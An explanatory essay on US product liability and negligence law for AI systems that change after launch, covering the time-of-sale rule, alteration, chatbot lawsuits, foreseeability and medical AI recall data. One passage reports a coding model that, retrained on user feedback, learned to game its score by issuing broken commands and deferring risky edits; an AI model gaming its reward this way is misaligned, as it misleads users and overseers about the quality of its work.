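# Legal Diligence Before Release for AI Systems That Change After Launch

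## How liability law works and the ways an AI system can change after launch

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury, usually for money. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed most of its rules case by case. The two parts that matter most to a company that makes AI systems are negligence and strict product liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person in the same position would take. Strict product liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, whether or not the maker was careless.

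Courts act only after someone is hurt, so liability law has an indirect effect on what happens before a release. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to look for their causes early. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, treats this incentive to test before launch as the rationale of American product liability law. Diligence is the testing, planning and record-keeping a developer does to find and reduce risks before releasing a system or an update. An update is a new version of the software or model that the developer sends to a system already in use.

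### Negligence and strict product liability

In a negligence case, the plaintiff (the person who sues) usually has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, illustrates duty with motorists, who owe reasonable care to pedestrians and other drivers, and doctors, who owe their patients the stricter duty of meeting their profession's standard. Breach means falling short of the duty, either by acting or by failing to act. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes California's standard jury instruction, under which jurors decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation.

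Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between the two is direct enough to justify making the defendant pay. The second requirement typically rules out injuries that the defendant could not reasonably have anticipated. Damage means an injury that courts recognise, which includes bodily injury and damage to property but often excludes lost revenue on its own.

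When a developer is accused of testing too little, much of the dispute may be over causation. Suppose a company skips some safety tests and its chatbot then gives advice that injures a user. The user must prove both that the company skipped the tests and that running them would have made a difference, because the company would then have held the model back or added safeguards. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that this is so hard to prove with opaque AI models that strict liability should replace negligence for them. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This answer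 is convincing where a developer hardly tested at all, but it helps a plaintiff less where the developer tested a good deal and the dispute is over one more test.

Strict product liability removes the question of care. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plaintiff generally needs to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time of the sale, and that the defect caused an injury. Everything then hangs on the word "defective", and American courts recognise three kinds of defect:

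- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own blueprint. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass.
- A design defect is a flaw in the plan of a product, shared by every copy, that makes it unreasonably dangerous.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that is not obvious.

Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. For design defects, most American courts ask whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and some require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have kept the benefits and lowered the risk. For warnings, they ask what was reasonable. A design claim is therefore much like a negligence claim, except that the jury examines the product rather than the maker's conduct.

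Copies of a program are ordinarily identical, so most liability arguments about software concern design and warnings rather than manufacturing. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* illustrates all three kinds of defect with a hypothetical AI system that reads MRI scans and keeps learning after its sale. If the system is unreliable on low-resolution images and the maker doesn't say so, an injured patient can allege a failure to warn. If it learns from thousands of scans to spot some abnormalities better and others much worse, the patient can allege a design defect, arguing that the designers should have prevented that trade-off. If the maker promised that the system would also learn from radiologists' corrections but accidentally left the feature out, the patient can allege a manufacturing defect. Brookings, a think tank, argues that courts should hold the company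 responsible in all these cases because it sold the capacity to learn as an advantage and priced it accordingly. This is a proposal, not a description of past rulings. It is also open to dispute whether strict liability applies to AI at all, because courts have traditionally applied it to tangible products and negligence to services, and AI doesn't fit neatly into either category.

### Goods that leave the maker's hands

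Both bodies of law developed their modern form around physical goods. In the nineteenth century, injured people could usually sue only someone they had a contract with. A car buyer could sue the dealer, and only the dealer could sue the factory. *MacPherson v. Buick*, a New York decision of 1916, ended that limit for negligence, so a driver or a pedestrian could sue the manufacturer. Strict liability followed with mass production. Sharkey lists the reasons judges gave for it: the manufacturer was best placed to test and gather data, it could spread the cost of accidents through insurance or prices, and consumers had little hope of proving what went wrong on an assembly line. In 1965 the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by legal scholars, adopted strict liability.

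Once the car and the bottle left the factory, their makers could write to customers or ask for the goods back, but they could no longer alter the products. Judging a product as it was on the day of sale made sense when the maker had no control over it afterward.

Many AI companies keep control of their products after release. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, answered that it had tested each model before and after release and had updated the model in light of the results. This passage, which Ramakrishnan quotes, is a defendant's pleading and doesn't prove that the testing was good, but it describes a kind of control that a bottler doesn't have over bottles it has sold. The European Union has written the maker's continuing control into its new product liability directive.

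### Five kinds of change

An AI model is a mathematical function, and training sets the numbers inside it, called weights or parameters. A locked model is one whose parameters stay fixed until the maker releases a new version. Besides the model, the product a user meets includes instructions, stored memories, connected tools and often another company's model underneath. When people say an AI system is "changing", they may mean any of five things, and the differences matter for liability because they determine who could have tested what.

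| Kind of change | Who decides on it | Can anyone test it before it reaches users? | Do all users get the same system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version released by the maker | The maker | Yes | Usually, once the rollout ends |
| Retraining on data from the field | The maker, often through an automated process | Yes, between training and release | Usually, except during trials on some users |
| Continuous learning from use | Nobody decides on each change; the maker chose the method of learning | Only the method and its limits, not each result | Often not, if each copy learns separately |
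| Change around a locked model | The maker, a business customer, the user or a supplier | The maker can test its own changes, but often not other people's | Often not |
| Drift | Nobody | No, though the maker can watch for it | Yes, but it may work worse for some of them |

Most AI in use in 2026 changes in the ways shown in the first and fourth rows. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence for large language models, the systems behind chatbots: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Evaluators test a fixed object, and their findings hold until the next version. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights. The pace of releases, however, does change. Last Week in AI's *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some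 Dots* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol and Luna, while its rival Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

Retraining on field data can make the interval much shorter. Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from sessions with its Composer model and turns users' reactions into a score. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the whole cycle takes about five hours. In trials that gave different versions to different users, the share of the model's edits that users kept rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

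Composer also learned unwanted behaviors. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts carried no penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it lost no points for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues caught the second habit through monitoring, which suggests that the tests before each release were not enough to stop it. Even so, someone at Cursor had set a test that each version must pass, which is a form of release decision, though a minimal one with five hours per version.

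Continuous learning is change in a system's behaviour produced by its own use, without a separate release decision for each change. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. S&P Global describes an Nvidia technique that updates a model's weights while the model processes input, but notes that the weights stay frozen during use in most generative AI products. Some narrower industrial products are already labelled as continual learning. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) presents one such feature from MVTec, which makes image-recognition software for factories. A buyer assessing liability needs to find out whether such software adapts on its own or only after an engineer starts retraining, because the label doesn't show which.

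Such learning could undo the behavior the maker tested. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they take in new, and the weights that store a model's skills also make it refuse dangerous requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant whose users object when it refuses. Most of them have honest reasons, so an assistant that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less. Wilf-Townsend offers a thought experiment in which blame is hard to assign. A developer builds a model that does not discriminate, a second company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but is the least able of the three to detect it.

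Changes to the system around a locked model are already widespread, though they attract less attention than changes to the model's weights. A system can behave differently next week because it has stored a memory or, as Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* notes, because an AI agent has revised its own instructions. These changes are easier to reverse than changes to weights, since an engineer can delete a bad document but can't reliably remove an unwanted behavior from the weights. They are harder to foresee when another company or person makes them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 sends cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Last Week in AI. A customer who chose one model may therefore get some answers from another.

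Drift is loss of performance because the world or the users change while the model stays the same. (The Oxford group uses the word in almost the reverse sense, for a model that changes from its tested state by learning.) *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models for maintenance decisions using data from the manufacturer Bosch, whose product configurations grew to 25 over five years. A model trained on the early configurations had to handle later ones it had never seen, but updating it risked making it forget earlier ones still in operation. Methods designed to limit forgetting cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent against the alternatives. Factory maintenance is very different from personal injury, but the study gives a reason not to assume that leaving a model unchanged is safe.

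### An app that advises insulin doses

All five kinds of change can occur in one product, such as a hypothetical phone app that advises people with type 1 diabetes on insulin doses. These patients need to take insulin because their bodies make little or none. The app bases its advice on readings from a glucose sensor on the patient's arm and a description of the next meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can push it low enough to cause a seizure or death. In the United States, the app would be a medical device, and its maker could ask the regulator to approve some later changes in advance.

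The maker retrains the model every month on data pooled from its patients, tests the new version and sends it to every phone. Between updates, the app adapts to each patient. It uses recent readings to estimate how far one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose, and nobody at the company reviews the estimate.

Suppose the true figure for one patient is 50 milligrams per decilitre. At a reading of 250, with a target of 120, the correct dose is 130 divided by 50, or 2.6 units. Then the patient catches flu. Illness makes insulin less effective, and over a week the app lowers its figure to 30. The patient recovers, but the app is slow to adjust. At the next reading of 250 it advises 130 divided by 30, or about 4.3 units. That dose would lower the patient's reading to roughly 35, and doctors regard anything below 54 as serious.

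That month's release had no fault as the maker tested it, and the same version gave sound advice to a patient who stayed healthy. The monthly update carries a different danger, because a new version can improve the average dose but make doses worse for a small group, such as young children, and it reaches all of them at about the same time. The app also relies on a supplier's language model to turn "two slices of pizza" into grams of carbohydrate, and the supplier can replace that model at any time. If patients switch to a new sensor that reads slightly high, the advised doses become too large even though neither the model nor the rest of the app has changed.

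## Defect judged at the time of sale

A patient harmed by that insulin app would be suing over a dose that the app calculated months after its maker sold it, but American courts would begin with the date of sale. Under section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1998, a product is defective only if the defect existed "at the time of sale or distribution". Section 402A of the 1965 Restatement has a similar limit and applies only to a product that is "expected to and does reach the user or consumer without substantial change". Courts can adopt either text as law, and most states have adopted section 402A, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter that reprints both.

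The rule makes the two sides argue about the product's condition when it left the factory. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a Texas builder crashed his pickup truck about three months after buying it. He said the rear axle had come loose and caused the crash, while Ford said the crash had torn the axle loose. The trial judge asked jurors whether the truck had a manufacturing defect when it left Ford's possession, and they sided with the builder. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told jurors that a manufacturing defect must be a departure from Ford's own specifications. It added that a product's failure generally doesn't prove a defect by itself. Nobody claimed that the truck's design had changed after the sale, but the maker of a system that learns can make nearly that argument about its product.

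### Weighing one design against another

Under the 1998 Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. However, Sharkey reports that although most courts weigh a design's benefits against its risks (the risk-utility test), few require a specific alternative. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) explains that in Minnesota, for example, plaintiffs do not have to prove a feasible alternative as part of their basic case. Even so, a plaintiff who can describe a better design will find it much easier to show that the risks outweigh the benefits.

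An obvious candidate for the insulin app is a limit that keeps its estimate of the patient's response to insulin within 20 per cent of a figure set by her doctor. During her flu, the estimate had fallen from 50 to 30. With the limit, it could have fallen only to 40. At a reading of 250, with a target of 120, the app would then have advised 130 divided by 40, or 3.25 units, and the recovered patient's glucose would have dropped to about 88. Under the original design, it dropped to roughly 35.

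The limit can make a dose too small. If 30 was the right figure during the flu, 3.25 units would have brought a reading of 250 down only to about 153, still well above the target. Jurors would have to weigh some days of high readings against one dose that could cause a seizure. Most would probably prefer the limit, although the maker could answer that some patients' needs change by more than 20 per cent and that the limit would leave them worse off until a doctor reset the figure.

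An alternative is harder to specify for a large language model. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that developers argue this kind of analysis suits such models badly. Their argument is reasonable for the weights, since no expert can pick out a few of a model's billions of weights and say what they should have been. But a product's design also includes choices that engineers can describe and change, such as whether the system remembers past conversations, what feedback it learns from and how quickly it learns.

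### Knowledge that arrives after the sale

A court examines the version of the product that existed on the date of sale. Whether it may judge that version using knowledge that nobody had until later is a separate question, which the New Jersey Supreme Court answered in two different ways within two years.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers and their families sued companies that had sold asbestos without warnings. The companies wanted to show that nobody could have discovered the danger at the time of sale. The court refused to allow this defence. It reasoned that the companies could spread the cost of the injuries through their prices, that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research, and that a trial over what scientists could have discovered decades earlier would confuse jurors.

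*Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) concerned a woman whose teeth were discoloured after she took an antibiotic as a child. This time the court asked what the maker knew or should have known when it sold the drug, and it confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. But it required the maker to prove that information about the danger had not been reasonably available.

Most American courts now take an approach closer to *Feldman*. Massachusetts, for instance, stopped judging warnings by hindsight in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. Both New Jersey cases were about warnings, but the 1998 Restatement limits design claims in the same way, to "foreseeable" risks. The choice matters for AI because researchers regularly discover new kinds of failure in models already in use. If courts judged by hindsight, a model sold in 2026 could be defective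 because of a failure that researchers first described in 2028. Under *Feldman*, that failure could make the model defective only if the maker should have found the problem by 2026. Where the maker has to prove that it couldn't have found it, its testing records will be much of its evidence.

### The defence from the date of sale

A maker can turn these rules into a defence:

1. A product is defective only if the defect existed when the maker sold or distributed it.
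2. On that date, this system was free of defects.
3. The behaviour that hurt the plaintiff arose later, through learning or an update.
4. The product was therefore not defective, and the maker is not strictly liable.

The conclusion follows from the first two statements. The third supports the second, but less than it seems to, because a harm can appear late even if its cause was there from the start. The defence also leaves the plaintiff free to sue in negligence or for breach of a duty that arose after the sale. Within strict liability, there are three possible replies to the defence.

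One argument is that the design already had the capacity to learn badly on the day of sale. The insulin app reached the patient with a learning rule that could cut the estimate by 40 per cent in a week without requiring a doctor's approval. Courts firmly support the general principle. For example, a bottle with a hairline fracture is defective when it leaves the plant, even if it explodes a month later. So far, mostly scholars have extended this principle to learned behaviour. Brookings argued for the extension using a hypothetical MRI reader, and Sharkey argues that existing doctrine can already deal with products that adapt after sale.

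This reply is convincing when the plaintiff can name what was wrong with the learning rule, but weak when she can say only that the system could learn something harmful, which is true of any system that learns. A court that accepted that as enough would come close to treating the injury as proof of the defect, which the Texas court refused to do in the case of Ford's truck.

A second reply is that each update is a new distribution. The Restatement's wording supports this, because section 2 applies at the time of sale "or distribution", and section 20 extends "distribution" to commercial transactions other than sales. So it shouldn't matter that users pay nothing extra for a new version. If this reply is right, the insulin app gets a new distribution date every month, and Cursor's coding model, with its five-hour cycle, gets nearly five a day. The maker is responsible for what it should have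 known, and for the safer designs available, by each date. An update also weakens the maker's claim that the product changed after it left the maker's hands, since the maker sent the change.

Plaintiffs already aim their claims at particular versions. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes a suit in which the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed when running on the model GPT-4o. This is an allegation, not a ruling, and it is not yet an established rule that an update resets the time at which a defect is judged. Under that approach, plaintiffs must also show which version they were using and that the flaw was in it. The approach doesn't cover continuous learning, because the maker distributes nothing new.

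The most ambitious reply is that a maker that never gives up its product can't rely on the moment of sale. The old reason for the rule was that the maker lost control of the product, which isn't true of a company that can alter it at any time. The closest American authority is *Samuel Friedland Family Enterprises v. Amoroso* (1994), in which the Florida Supreme Court extended strict liability to businesses that lease products out, for the same reasons that justify it for manufacturers and sellers. A company can thus be strictly liable without selling anything. But rented goods come back between customers, so a court can treat each rental as a separate distribution, and the case doesn't make the owner answerable for every moment between distributions.

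This reply has the least support of the three in American case law. It is also the only one that would cover some kinds of drift, such as the switch to a glucose sensor that reads slightly high, where the maker has released nothing and the learning rule works as planned. Strict liability for such drift would amount to a duty to keep the product safe for as long as people use it. A maker could escape that duty by giving up its ability to send updates, and then nobody could repair the app.

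The EU has tied liability to control by legislation, but whether American judges should do so without a statute is disputed. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general common-law rules, adapted case by case, usually handle new technology better than statutes written for it. The time-of-sale rule is a hard test of that view because its wording specifies the date at which a defect is judged.

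### Changes made by other people

A manufacturer can also argue that someone else altered the product. The leading New York case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A 17-year-old worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate to suit its bead-making process. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, even if it might have foreseen the change, because the employer had substantially changed the machine after it left the manufacturer's possession and control.

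*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) limited that protection. Another 17-year-old, working in a grocery shop, lost his hand in a meat grinder after someone had removed its guard. Hobart had sold the grinder with the guard attached but without a warning against using it unguarded, and knew that many buyers took the guards off. The same court held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn even where the alteration would defeat a claim about the design. It reasoned, in effect, that a warning costs little and that the maker may know of a danger that the worker doesn't.

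When a system learns from a user's data in ordinary use, an AI company has a poor argument that the user altered it. The patient wore the sensor, entered her meals and caught flu, and the maker's program turned her readings into a new estimate using a rule the maker had written. The employer in *Robinson* disabled a safety feature, whereas the patient followed the app's instructions. Section 402A doesn't help the maker much either, because the app reached her without substantial change and changed only afterwards, as its maker intended.

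The argument is much stronger when a customer works against the design. A company that retrains a downloaded model to remove its refusals has done something very like cutting a hole in a safety gate. A patient who enters meals she hasn't eaten to get larger doses is a less clear case, and the maker would probably call that misuse rather than alteration. The Oxford group's increasingly compliant coding assistant is more like the insulin app, because its users only used it, and the maker chose to have it learn from their satisfaction.

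Sharkey would hold makers responsible even for some changes made by others. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that makers of turbines and other ship equipment delivered without asbestos could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, she suggests, the maker of an image generator may have to warn or build in safeguards once it learns that users are retraining it to produce abusive images. But *DeVries* is a maritime law decision and applies only where the product *requires* the dangerous part. An image generator doesn't require retraining on illegal material. The insulin app does require the patient's data, so the case fits a product that learns from its users better than it fits her example.

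### Whether software is a product

All of these arguments assume that the software is a product and not a service. A plaintiff who stresses the maker's continuing control makes that harder to argue, because software that a company runs on its own servers and adjusts every few weeks looks much like a service. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, think that AI agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, and that negligence may suit them better.

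Under the 1998 Restatement, a product is tangible personal property, plus items such as electricity whose distribution and use are similar enough. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), writing for practising lawyers, say the older prevailing view was that software falls outside this definition. The best-known ruling on an algorithm, *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), is consistent with that view. A mother sued over a risk-scoring tool that New Jersey courts used in deciding whom to release before trial, after a released man allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her product liability claim because the tool's developer had not distributed it commercially, and because its output was information and recommendations rather than anything like tangible property. The decision is non-precedential, and its first ground wouldn't help the seller of a paid app.

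An older case is more encouraging for someone injured by the insulin app. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to treat the book's contents as a product, but it distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass. It said software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be treated like the charts. That remark isn't binding because the decision didn't depend on it, but an app that calculates a dose is much more like a compass than a book.

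The most discussed ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025 from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an intense attachment to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the product claims, arguing that its app was a service. The judge noted that courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, but that a Florida trial court had allowed a product claim over a defect in the Lyft driver's app. She likewise treated Character.AI as a product for claims arising from the app's own defects, such as the failure to confirm users' ages or the programming of human mannerisms, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

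The court was deciding a motion to dismiss, so it had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. It also did not need to consider change after launch, because each defect it listed was a standing feature of the app. Learned behaviour is harder to classify, because a rule for learning is a design choice but what a chatbot learns comes out as words. The ruling touches on alteration by users, who could create their own characters. Garcia alleged that these characters depended mainly on the company's programming and training data, and the judge took that as true without deciding whether customisation could ever shift responsibility to the user.

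In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman argues that product liability should be limited to physical goods. He rejects the distinction between an app and its content because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that designing an app is itself expression, which the First Amendment protects, and that an app can't be defective for omitting age checks that the government may not constitutionally require. A month after the *Garcia* ruling, the US Supreme Court weakened this last argument somewhat when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The objection about content remains serious for learned behaviour, but less so for a missing reporting button or an insulin dose.

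No appeals court reviewed *Garcia*. The judge declined in July 2025 to certify an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI entered bankruptcy proceedings in October and is looking for a buyer. The *Garcia* order answers the product question, but only for the purpose of letting the claims proceed. Lawyers disagree about what it decided, and a law firm's guide, Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate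 product liability claims*, treats the question as having remained open.

The next answers may come from the suits against OpenAI. A California court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, and its order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) put challenges to the complaints on hold. In April a federal judge refused to halt *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death suit that includes strict liability claims. He decided only whether the case should wait for the state ones, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues, among other things, that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

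Litigation over social media suggests that whether a platform counts as a product may decide some claims but not others. A federal court in California has examined platforms feature by feature and allowed some product claims. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), the Los Angeles County Superior Court held that the platforms are not products but let the negligence claims continue. In March 2026 a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. The court had declined to extend product liability to them, a decision that SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* treats as regrettable.

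## What a developer can foresee before release

A negligence claim like the one in *K.G.M. v. Meta* can succeed even if software is not a product, but it depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable developer, knowing what the defendant knew or should have known when it acted, would have recognised a risk of that general type of harm. The defendant usually does not need to have predicted exactly how the harm would happen.

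Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that American courts consider foreseeability at three stages of a negligence case. A judge may consider it when deciding whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a package of fireworks to fall, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. Arizona, Wisconsin and a few other states have since removed foreseeability from this stage. Most states have kept it, and their courts often consider whether the plaintiff's particular injury was foreseeable, rather than the general range of danger.

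The jury considers foreseeability again when it decides on breach. At this stage, most courts do not require the exact injury to be foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both were equally careless because they took the same risk. When the jury weighs risks against precautions, it considers how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was.

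The jury must also find proximate cause, a direct enough link between the breach and the injury. It asks whether the injury was "of the same general nature" as the risk the defendant should have foreseen. How the injury happened can matter at this stage, because a plaintiff may lose if the harm came through a very unexpected chain of events. Courts can still find an injury foreseeable when the chain is unusual. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, the court did so where a railway engine ran round a circular track after one collision and injured a passenger in a second.

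For the insulin app, the general type of harm is an overdose, which the app's maker knows is possible. The maker doesn't need to have foreseen that one patient's flu would cause one.

Many cases will be harder, and much will depend on how broadly each side describes the harm. A plaintiff's lawyer will describe it in general terms, but a description as broad as "an AI system might hurt someone" makes every injury foreseeable. The developer's lawyer will describe the whole chain of events, and with enough detail, such as the date the patient had the flu, no injury is foreseeable. A more useful description names the injury and the way the system went wrong, such as an overdose caused by an estimate that adapted to a temporary illness. That is specific enough for the developer to have tested for it.

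### Behaviour that nobody programmed

A developer can argue that learned behaviour is inherently unforeseeable, because its engineers wrote a method of learning and the system learned the harmful behaviour by itself. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee has asked how a "reasonable person" could foresee what a model will do if the people who built it cannot.

This argument confuses predicting an output with recognising a type of harm. Neither of Cardi's drunk drivers could have predicted what he would hit. What a system learns also depends partly on what its makers wrote. Cursor's scoring rule encouraged its Composer model to put off risky edits, though nobody at the company programmed it to. That influence is easier to see afterwards, and courts try to keep hindsight out of negligence cases. Still, AI researchers had known for years that models exploit gaps in how they are scored, so a developer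 could expect some exploit of this kind without knowing which.

Abungu goes further and argues that developers create the unpredictability themselves. They choose large neural networks because these are more accurate than simpler, more transparent models, and they choose reinforcement learning, in which a model finds its own way to a high score, because they don't want to specify every decision. Abungu therefore considers it unfair to let developers escape liability because the resulting system is unpredictable. When an autonomous AI agent injures someone, Abungu proposes that judges deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care should accept physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse as a foreseeable category of harm. Juries would still examine the facts when deciding breach and proximate cause.

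The proposal is sensible, but the argument for it is stronger for some systems than for others. Abungu's examples of more transparent models include decision trees and rule-based systems, which can't do most of what people use a large language model for. The developer of a language model therefore often had to choose between an opaque system and no system. The argument works much better against the maker of a dose calculator, who could have used a formula that a doctor can check.

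Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that AI developers have little incentive to find out how their systems might fail. People judge AI systems by what they know of other people, so they are bad at predicting these failures. Developers could learn much more by testing, but a company that hasn't tested can more convincingly claim that it did not know. Under the "should have known" standard, a developer can't rely on ignorance that reasonable testing would have cured. The plaintiff must still show what the testing would have revealed, for example by citing published research on similar systems.

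### Recalls of medical AI

Medicine has the longest public record of AI failures after release, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists of the AI devices it authorises and of device recalls. Most of these devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, under which the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but usually doesn't have to test it on patients first. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counts 1,357 AI devices on the American market, 78 per cent of them in radiology, and argues that most have had no forward-looking study of whether patients do better.

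Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent) in 182 events. Of these events, 79 (43.4 per cent) came within a year of clearance, about double the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, accounting for 109 events. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty.

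These figures help a plaintiff who argues that more testing would have exposed a fault, but they are much weaker evidence of deterioration. A device that fails in its first year may have been faulty when it was cleared, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process overlooks early failures. Their category for recalls caused by changes after marketing contains at most two of the 182 events, since the other four categories account for 180. This doesn't show that updates are safe, because the study left out software updates that nobody had labelled as recalls. A bad update that a company quietly repaired would not appear in it.

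Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised between 1995 and August 2024, using American adverse event reports and safety notices from 18 European countries as well as recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 43 devices (4.8 per cent), half of them within about 15 months. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent for devices with one.

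The difference shrank once Ren and colleagues allowed for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one. The ranges around these estimates, 1.6 to 16.8 per cent and 1.2 to 12.7 per cent, overlap almost entirely, which isn't surprising with only 43 recalls. The association between missing evidence and recalls is plausible, but this study supports it less firmly than the one by Lee and colleagues. The two samples also share many devices, so the studies don't independently confirm each other.

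Among the 43 recalled devices in the set of 903, the most commonly reported problem, affecting 12 devices, was how people used them, including in ways the manufacturer had not expected. Twenty-two of the 43 had no matching report in either the American database or the European notices, so monitoring such reports cannot replace testing.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, an analysis of the same 903 devices, found published clinical studies for 13 of the recalled ones. Only two of the 13 had results broken down by age. The maker of the insulin app would need such a breakdown to notice that an update had made doses worse for young children.

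A recall count includes only failures that someone detected and a company acted on. It can't give a failure rate, because it doesn't show how many patients the device assessed or how many errors nobody noticed. A careful company that monitors its product may recall it more often than a careless one. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53.2 per cent of the devices but accounted for 91.8 per cent of recalls. They suggest that investor pressure may lead to hasty launches, but larger companies may also have more devices in use and better systems for finding faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

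Recall data can miss a model's poor performance, as an older case shows. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, also supplied a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. On this measure, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

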